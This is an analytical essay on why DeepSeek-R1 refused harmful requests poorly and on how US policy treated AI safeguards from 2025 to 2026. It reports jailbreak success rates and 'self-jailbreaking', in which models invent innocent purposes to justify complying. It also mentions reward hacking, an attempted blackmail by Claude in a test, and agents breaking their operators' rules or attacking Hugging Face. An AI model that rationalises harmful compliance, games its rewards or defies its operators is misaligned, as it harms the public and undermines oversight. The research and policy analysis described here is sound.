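DeepSeek probably gave R1 too little safety training to offset the way reasoning training weakens a model's refusals. Downloaded copies also lacked the filter on DeepSeek's own service. Cisco suspected that cheap training methods were a cause, but that explanation has less support. Nobody has published an experiment that isolates the cause in R1, so the evidence for each explanation comes from comparisons between models.

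### Cheap training

Cisco wrote that DeepSeek's "cost-efficient training methods" may have compromised R1's safety. It named reinforcement learning, distillation and "chain-of-thought self-evaluation", in which a model checks its own written-out steps. But Cisco compared finished models, six of them from five companies, and the models differed in data, size, filters and much else. To isolate the effect of one method, testers would have to train the same model with and without it.

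Distillation, as Cisco described it, cannot have weakened the full R1, because DeepSeek finished that model before using distillation to make the small ones. It does seem to have weakened those. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled R1 model did worse than the original model in every safety test. This makes it more likely that some of the 12% of unsafe answers Arrieta and colleagues got from the 70B version came from DeepSeek's retraining rather than from Meta's Llama.

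Test results from other models count against a low budget as the explanation. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o came from companies that spend far more than DeepSeek, but they did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. DeepSeek-V3 has the same inexpensive base as R1, yet in DeepSeek's own test it was nearly as resistant to ready-made jailbreaks as GPT-4o.

Teaching a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests costs little. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to do this with 1,000 examples and about ten minutes of training on eight chips. A company that could afford to train R1 could easily have afforded the same training. The researchers did not test jailbreaks, which are harder to resist.

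One of Cisco's readers objected to the word "compromised" because it implied that DeepSeek's methods had damaged the safeguards. The reader thought it more accurate to say that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on building them.

### Reasoning training

Cisco's suggestion is more plausible as a claim about reasoning than about cost, because developers of expensive reasoning models also use reinforcement learning. If learning to reason makes a model more compliant, a reasoning model should comply with more harmful requests than a similar model without that training.

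Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) made this comparison between R1 and V3 in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. The team, based mainly at Mila and McGill University in Canada, gave both models 200 HarmBench requests without jailbreaks and used the classifier Llama Guard to flag harmful replies. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Subject | Requests | Harmful replies, R1 | Harmful replies, V3 |
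|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 (46.4%) | 1 (3.6%) |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 (42.5%) | 14 (35.0%) |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 (58.8%) | 17 (50.0%) |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 7 (12.1%) | 2 (3.4%) |
| General harm | 21 | 2 (9.5%) | 1 (4.8%) |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 (5.3%) | 1 (5.3%) |
| All | 200 | 60 (30.0%) | 36 (18.0%) |

R1 gave 24 more harmful replies than V3, and half of the difference came from the 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. On the other 172 requests, R1 gave 47 harmful replies and V3 gave 35. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time. The evidence that R1 was less safe than V3 is therefore strong for requests about these weapons and drugs, but only suggestive for other requests.

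The comparison also isn't a true before-and-after test, because DeepSeek made both R1 and V3 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and gave each its own later training. R1 therefore didn't start with V3's refusals, though it may have learned some from the V3 training data that DeepSeek reused. R1's worse result could come from the reasoning training or from weaker safety training.

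Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect. They put 1,000 harmful questions to a Qwen model and to three reasoning models that different developers had made from it. Then they trained the reasoning models to refuse and tested them again. They measured reasoning with GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Harmful answers | GPQA score | Harmful answers after refusal training | GPQA score after refusal training |
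|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model, 32B | 16.7% | 40.4% | not trained | not trained |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 58.6% | 0.8% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7% | 55.6% | 6.3% | 40.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 1.2% | 34.9% |

All three reasoning models gave harmful answers more often than the original, and the better a model had become at science questions, the more often it did so. Some of the questions were trivial (one asked for a Spanish swear word), so the percentages overstate the danger. But every model got the same questions, and the increases are large.

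The refusal training almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also erased all the models' gains on GPQA. Huang and colleagues also tried a milder version, using examples with long reasoning before each refusal. After this training, DeepSeek's distilled model lost only 1 point on GPQA but still answered 42.1% of the questions harmfully. A company trying to match o1 on reasoning tests would have had a motive to limit safety training, although there is no evidence that DeepSeek did so deliberately.

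*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) investigated why reasoning training has this effect. Yong and Bach tested models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, again without jailbreaks. The original models complied less than 5% of the time. The reasoning models made by training them on harmless material, such as mathematics and code, complied 60% to 95% of the time. Yong and Bach set a low bar for harm, a rating of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they used the same bar for the original and reasoning models.

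In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, the written-out reasoning contained an excuse for complying, such as an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models had become much more inclined to help with such requests, even though they could still classify them as unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy when asked to.

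Yong and Bach also measured activity inside one of the models, s1.1-7B. On harmful requests, its internal signal for compliance was strongly positive, whereas the signal in the Qwen model it was built from was strongly negative. When they strengthened the signal for harmfulness partway through the reasoning, s1.1-7B began to refuse again. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of scores, but s1.1-7B is about a hundredth the size of R1.

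Other researchers now treat the loss of safety as an established problem. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes it as a possible side effect of reasoning training, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study that found the same loss in models that also process images.

However, reinforcement learning is not harmful in itself. Yong and Bach tested some models that had learned to reason only by reinforcement learning and others that had learned only by copying examples, and both kinds became more compliant with harmful requests. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning that rewarded safe reasoning improved both safety and reasoning in several model families. So what the training rewards seems to matter more than the method. On reasoning tasks, DeepSeek rewarded R1 mainly for correct answers.

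A reasoning model can also be hard to jailbreak. OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's test, and o3-mini gave Arrieta and colleagues few unsafe answers even when a request got past OpenAI's filter. Part of o1's resistance may also come from a filter. In DeepSeek's own tests, o1 refused about half of plain questions, and DeepSeek presumed that OpenAI was running strict controls outside the model. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its resistance comes from training and how much from filtering.

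Reasoning training weakens refusals if a developer does nothing about it, but a small fix can work for plain requests. The clearest example is s1.1-7B, which has no filter. After Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safe reasoning to its training, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance.

### Little safety training, or training aimed elsewhere

DeepSeek did give R1 safety training, but late and briefly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and the rewards for being helpful and harmless applied only in the final 400. If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier stage, the model saw at most

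400 × 32 = 12,800 questions

under those rewards, and only some of them concerned safety.

DeepSeek stopped there because it found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. Marjanović and colleagues called R1's harmful answers unsurprising, because the model "has not undergone extensive safety training". *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* also suggests that R1's safety training may have been insufficient.

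The result with 50 examples shows that the amount of training matters less if its content is well chosen. DeepSeek's priorities may therefore have mattered as much as its effort. The company's description of its safety test subjects mentions gambling, marital fidelity and academic honesty, but not chemical or biological weapons, although the instructions for its filter do mention "controlled biochemicals". The omission fits R1's poor result on chemical and biological weapons in the Canadian test, but a list of test subjects is only indirect evidence of what DeepSeek trained the model on.

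If DeepSeek had aimed its safety work at Chinese regulators, R1 should do well by their standard. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, tested this in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They used Chinese questions based on the government's safety requirements for generative AI. The models had to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions in one part, and were supposed to refuse risky questions in the other. The other models tested were all Chinese and mostly older.

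| Measure | R1 | V3 | Best result among the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content correctly identified | 71.41% | 84.17% | 91.13% |
| Risky questions refused, overall | 67.60% | 59.83% | 77.71% |
| Refused, "violation of values" | 93.98% | 86.47% | 90.98% |
| Refused, discrimination | 31.98% | 23.86% | 59.69% |

R1's results were mixed. It identified risky content less reliably than V3 and refused fewer risky questions overall than the best Qwen model. But it refused more questions than any other model in the "violation of values" category, which includes separatism and extremism and matters most to the Chinese government. R1 also refused more questions than V3 in both categories, the opposite of what Marjanović and colleagues' finding would suggest. Any tendency of R1 to refuse less than V3 evidently did not extend to all questions.

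These results moderately support the idea that DeepSeek aimed its efforts elsewhere. The other Chinese models also refused questions about values far more often than questions about discrimination, but the gap was 62 percentage points for R1, compared with 31 for the Qwen model with the best overall refusal rate. The percentages also show that the refusal questions covered only these two subjects, so the test doesn't measure R1's willingness to help with weapons.

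R1's political training may have lowered one of its scores. On multiple-choice questions about values, it got 64.91% right, compared with 91.98% for V3. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, R1 responded to a question about a disputed reef by stating China's official position instead of choosing an answer. If they marked such replies as wrong, this would have reduced R1's score.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that none of R1's replies to the risky questions were harmful. That is hard to reconcile with another of their examples, in which R1 suggested ways to bring about age discrimination. Their judge may have been lenient or used a narrow definition of harm.

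Adding safety training to R1 is a more direct way to find out whether it lacked any. Huawei and Zhejiang University added some in September 2025, in a retrained version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. According to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*, Huawei announced the model on WeChat and said it had used 1,000 of its Ascend chips. DeepSeek does not appear to have been involved.

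Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports that the new version blocks nearly 100% of 14 common threats and has a success rate of over 40% against jailbreaks. These figures should count as a company's claims about its own product until someone else tests it. "Safe" also has a particular meaning here, because the model is supposed to avoid politically sensitive content as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime. (The name is not unique to Huawei's model. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) had already used it for a different retrained R1.)

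If Huawei's figures are right, R1's ability to reason did not make its failures on plain requests unavoidable. The lower figure for jailbreaks suggests that more refusal training alone would not have protected R1 from Cisco's attack. DeepSeek's V4 Pro showed the same pattern in FAR.AI's test.

DeepSeek could separate the effects of reasoning and safety training better than anyone outside the company. It has the versions of R1 from before the final training stage, and it published their scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Running its safety tests on those versions would show when the model became so compliant and how much the last 400 training steps helped.

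### Open weights and the missing filter

DeepSeek's filter runs as separate software on the company's servers, so it does not come with the R1 download. DeepSeek later published the instructions V3 is given for reviewing replies as part of the filter, so another company could build a similar filter.

Open weights should therefore matter most when testers compare a bare model with a filtered service, as DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of R1 with and without the filter showed. The same cause probably explains some of the difference between R1 and closed American models in other tests, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

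Some open-weight models give far fewer harmful replies than others, and the missing filter cannot explain the difference. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control of the filter but still decides how well to train the model to refuse. Marjanović and colleagues gave the same 200 requests to R1 and two small American open-weight models. R1 gave 60 harmful replies, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave 27, and Google's Gemma-2-9B gave one. The American gpt-oss also seems to have resisted CAISI's jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's models did.

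A company that hosts the model can add its own filter. One of Cisco's readers noted that Nvidia had packaged R1 for its customers and that Amazon offered it on Bedrock and SageMaker, its services for AI developers. The reader assumed that Nvidia was satisfied about the risks, perhaps after adding safeguards, and asked why the companies would offer R1 without warning of the weaknesses Cisco had found. This was a customer's guess rather than a statement by either company. Still, the same Chinese weights could have almost no protection on one American company's servers and strong protection on another's, depending on what each company had added.

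### What nationality adds

DeepSeek's nationality explains little about R1's compliance once these other factors are considered. V3 and R1 come from the same Chinese company and share a base model, yet R1 gave two-thirds more harmful replies in the Canadian test. V3 gave 36 harmful replies and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave 27, but that gap could be due to chance, since two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

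Models from American developers can have the same weakness. The reasoning models that became much more compliant in Yong and Bach's tests included Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron. Neither company had to satisfy a Chinese regulator, and both could have afforded more safety training.

DeepSeek's nationality is more useful for explaining what it trained R1 to refuse. Chinese developers must satisfy a regulator that prioritizes political content, and R1 refused questions about values more reliably than questions about discrimination. But the regulator still leaves developers plenty of choice. Alibaba is subject to it too, and its best Qwen model refused nearly twice as many questions about discrimination as R1 did.

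## What the China framing did to arguments for AI safety

If R1's weak safeguards were a problem that any developer's model might have, every developer needs rules, but if the danger comes from China, governments can respond with chip export controls, bans and tests of foreign models. In 2025 the US government kept its AI testing centre and told it to evaluate Chinese models, while testing remained voluntary for American developers. A year later the government used an export control against an American model, Anthropic's Fable 5, because of a reported jailbreak.

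### What each remedy could change

No single remedy would have covered R1, its successors and the American models with similar weaknesses.

| Remedy | Next model from Meta | Next model from DeepSeek | Copies of R1 that people already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard rules for American developers | would apply | no effect | no effect |
| Safeguard rules for companies that host models in the US | would apply on their servers | would apply on their servers | would apply on their servers |
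| Export controls on chips | no effect | could delay it or make it less capable | no effect |
| US ban on Chinese models | no effect | would stop law-abiding Americans from using it | would stop law-abiding Americans from using them |
| Government tests | could lead to fixes before release | could warn users | could warn users |

Chip controls would not make a Chinese model refuse more requests, because basic refusal training needs few chips. But a shortage of chips could make DeepSeek's next model less capable, and so less useful to an attacker. The argument for chip controls therefore depends on measurements of capability, such as Anthropic's, and Cisco's 100% attack success rate does little to support it.

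### What the companies asked for

Two American companies cited R1 in their proposals to the White House in March 2025, and Clark discussed it in his testimony that June.

| Subject | Anthropic, March 2025 | Lehane (OpenAI), March 2025 | Clark (Anthropic), June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | any powerful model, "foreign or domestic" | American models if the company volunteers, and foreign models | any model, for accidents as well as misuse |
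| Rules for American developers | required tests if evidence of critical risks appears | relief from state laws | no new rules requested |
| Chip exports | tighter controls | controls on China, fewer limits for allies | tighter controls |

Anthropic used R1 mainly to argue for testing. It asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute, give the government secure computers and expert staff, and have NIST develop national security tests. It also cited the growing abilities of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its case did not depend on a Chinese model.

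Anthropic was more cautious about binding rules. It believed developers, including itself, should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, but said the government first needed the means to gather that evidence. Its chip proposals were much more specific. Anthropic wanted to restrict the H20, a chip made for sale to China, and to lower the limit of 1,700 advanced chips that buyers in many countries could order without a review. Officials could have acted on these proposals at once, but its proposal for required tests had no date or threshold.

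OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily give the government information and access to their models in return for relief from the 781 AI bills that Lehane counted in state legislatures. He wanted the relief to cover state rules on the security of frontier models, citing California's SB 1047 as an example. He argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, which would help China compete.

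Lehane is probably right about enforcement, but that alone is not a good reason to remove the rules. If R1 was dangerous because it readily explained how to commit crimes, an American model with the same weakness would be dangerous too. Lehane could reply that one federal system would work better than dozens of state laws, but he wanted companies' participation in that system to be "purely voluntary."

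His proposed ban on Chinese models, one of several possible security conditions for data centres in allied countries, also had little to do with refusals. It covered models that violated users' privacy or created risks such as intellectual property theft, so it could still apply to a Chinese model that refused every harmful request.

Clark told the House committee that AI was "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem", and that winning the race with China would not be enough without safety. He used a hearing about China to ask for more testing of American models, including for behaviour like the attempted blackmail in Anthropic's test of Claude. But he did not ask Congress to require anything of American developers. He faulted DeepSeek for lacking the safety frameworks that American companies had adopted voluntarily, and he pointed out that Anthropic kept "full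 autonomy" over releases when it worked with government testers.

### CAISI's mandate and the Action Plan

Three weeks before Clark testified, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

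CAISI nevertheless got a substantial testing role. The US Department of Commerce told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems", to look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

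Some of this resembles OpenAI's submission. Lehane had suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single front door to the government, and CAISI became the industry's "primary point of contact". He had also asked for foreign models to be tested for back doors and malign influence. OpenAI may not have been the source, since officials could have had the same ideas themselves or heard them from others.

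The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has separate instructions for American and Chinese models. CAISI was to test frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It was also to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish these evaluations "as appropriate". The instruction about testing with developers does not mention publication.

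Selective publication can make a general weakness look specific to Chinese models, even if every published statement is true. If CAISI found the same weakness in a Chinese model and an American one but published only the Chinese result, readers would have no reason to suspect the American model. NewsGuard's practice of naming only newcomers had a similar effect on DeepSeek. CAISI reduced the problem in September 2025 by testing American models alongside DeepSeek's.

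The plan also justified testing American models partly by pointing to foreign rivals. Because the United States leads in AI, it argued, the risks in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". That is a good reason to look for dangerous abilities in American models but a weaker one to check their safeguards, since a foreign developer would train its own model and choose its own safeguards.

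The plan gave OpenAI part of what it wanted on state laws. Federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding that the rules might make less effective. The plan said the government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but justified the policy by American companies' need to keep their global lead.

One of the plan's firmest safety measures would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. If more suppliers adopted screening as a result, it could hinder an attacker who had used a Chinese model such as R1 as much as one who had used an American model such as Llama.

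American developers' cooperation with CAISI grew. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies the earlier agreements as those Anthropic and OpenAI made in August 2024.

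By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST says developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. Such tests help judge how dangerous a model could be, but they cannot measure how well the public version resists a jailbreak.

### What the framing gained

The best argument for the China framing is that it gave officials who disliked "AI safety" a reason to keep testing AI. Lutnick complained about earlier safety work, but he kept a testing centre and gave it a role in competing with China.

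Some supporters of AI rules saw the change as a success. In a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the institute's "core mission" would continue under a new name. It credited this to support from both parties, industry groups and the public. Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School also thought the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards. But Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation", and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory.

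When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic also welcomed the plan's support for CAISI and for research on how AI models work, how to control them and how to make them resist attacks. This research can improve American models as well as help the government understand Chinese ones.

It is harder to show that the China framing produced these gains. None of the documents says that the administration would have closed the institute without a mission against foreign AI. The companies had also made a general argument about biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the plan repeated. The most direct evidence that the framing mattered is the plan's "preview" argument, in which foreign rivals are a reason to test American models.

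The focus on China also brought the US centre for AI safety little money, and it did not protect the centre from problems with its leadership and publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the centre hired a director and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

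### What the framing cost

In July 2025 Carvao judged the institute's new name more harshly, arguing that it marked a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". CAISI's mandate supports part of this, since it includes opposing foreign regulation and securing American dominance of international standards. The red-team tests of R1 cannot have started the change, because President Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI on 23 January 2025, eight days before Cisco published its test.

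The framing also made American models the standard of comparison. Clark told Congress that if a model outscored frontier American models on Anthropic's tests, its abilities would deserve national security attention. This is a sensible warning sign for a foreign model, but it would fail as a general rule because the most capable American model could never trigger it, however dangerous. Clark did not propose it as a general rule, and he wanted the government to test American models too.

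Lutnick used CAISI's comparison as a reason to distrust foreign AI. A comparison can show which model is safer, but not whether that model is safe enough. The American reference models still answered some malicious requests, and NIST did not say what rate of such answers would be acceptable.

Lehane's submission is the clearest evidence that rivalry with China became an argument against domestic rules. His objection to state laws could be used against almost any safety rule that a Chinese company can ignore, even one that burdens American developers very little.

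Anthropic's example shows that people could warn about DeepSeek without opposing domestic rules. In its response to the Action Plan, Anthropic asked for a national standard requiring leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests, and said it wished the plan had done more on this. It also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It argued that its extra protections for Claude Opus 4 had not slowed innovation, though the company is not a neutral judge of that.

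The framing did not reliably produce chip controls either. In the same response, Anthropic objected that the administration had just reversed its position on selling the H20 to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department called Chinese models "adversary AI", but by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, which could help train such models. None of the chips had shipped by then.

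The effect on Chinese developers is less certain. Anthropic's March submission and Clark's testimony combined a warning about DeepSeek's safeguards with a request for tighter chip controls, which gave a Chinese company reason to doubt the warning. Some of the WeChat posts that ChinaTalk collected expressed this suspicion, but they were public commentary, not statements from DeepSeek. There is no evidence that a Chinese developer did less safety work because of American rhetoric, and Z.ai later released a model that resisted many public jailbreaks.

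### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government treated a reported jailbreak of an American model as a national security problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export-control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, so Americans also lost access, although the directive did not formally bar them.

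Mythos was Anthropic's most advanced model and was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was a version with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner had found a way around those safeguards that would give Fable the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised concerns with officials about frontier models in general, not only Anthropic's.

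Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding, saying the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an example. If Anthropic was right, suspending Fable removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Outsiders cannot check this, because most of the public detail comes from Anthropic and the government did not explain its concern in its letter.

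Anthropic also argued that probably no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", meaning one that unlocks a wide range of help the model is meant to refuse. Anthropic wrote that government recalls over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

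Anthropic, which had warned the White House about R1, was now defending its own model, Fable, by saying that every model has weaknesses. The two positions are compatible because R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons even when the malicious purpose was clear, while the reported weakness in Fable required a bypass and, by Anthropic's account, unlocked little. But the defence applies equally to Chinese developers, and it supports the view that jailbreaks are a general problem.

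An export control is a poor tool for this problem because it restricts people by nationality, and an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign one. It also sets no standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* attributes the dispute to fears that foreign adversaries would use the models for cyberattacks. The government treated a weakness in an American product as a foreign threat.

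Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In the passages quoted in news reports, he did not explain what made the safeguards appropriate. Safeguards had become a condition for using an American model, but other developers could not tell from the case what standard they had to meet.

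Gold wrote that the dispute highlighted the lack of a consistent regulatory framework. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners because of the model's abilities. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. None of these reports documents a political motive for the directive, though some people may suspect one because Anthropic was in a separate legal fight with the Pentagon at the time.

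Competition with China soon became an argument for lifting the controls. Investors and technology leaders warned that the freeze was giving Chinese rivals time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK. In 2025 Lutnick had cited the weakness of DeepSeek's models as a reason to prefer American AI. Critics of his department now argued that an American model should go back on sale because Chinese models were strong, despite a reported weakness in the American model's safeguards.

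### Safeguards as a domestic issue in late 2026

By the autumn, US agencies were also addressing accidents inside AI companies. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover cases where an agent breaks its operator's rules without anyone telling it to. The agencies do not treat actions that an attacker directs a hijacked agent to take as the primary cause of such an incident.

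The incident response practices include giving agents as little access as possible, preparing to shut them down quickly and using outside auditors. They apply to a developer's own systems in any country and do not require a foreign enemy, but they are voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says NIST presented them as progress on the Action Plan and that they built on a workshop held in May. The work therefore began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The practices also show that the Action Plan, though about winning a race, could lead to advice on controlling American models.

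CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by then, because the administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, critics feared that the government could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, a testing centre that depends on the White House may find it easier to publish unfavourable findings about a Chinese company than about an American one.

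Members of Congress were also discussing safeguards as a domestic matter. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues also describe changes to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents, require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models, and override only less strict state laws. The last change would give companies less relief from state laws than Lehane requested in 2025.

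The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, proposed giving the government power to stop the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. That power could provide the general legal basis the Fable directive lacked, if Congress also set a standard for using it.

Members of both parties were also trying to add chip controls on China to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese companies use them remotely. The House caucus promised to reduce AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. The bill on domestic safeguards had less support, since its Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.
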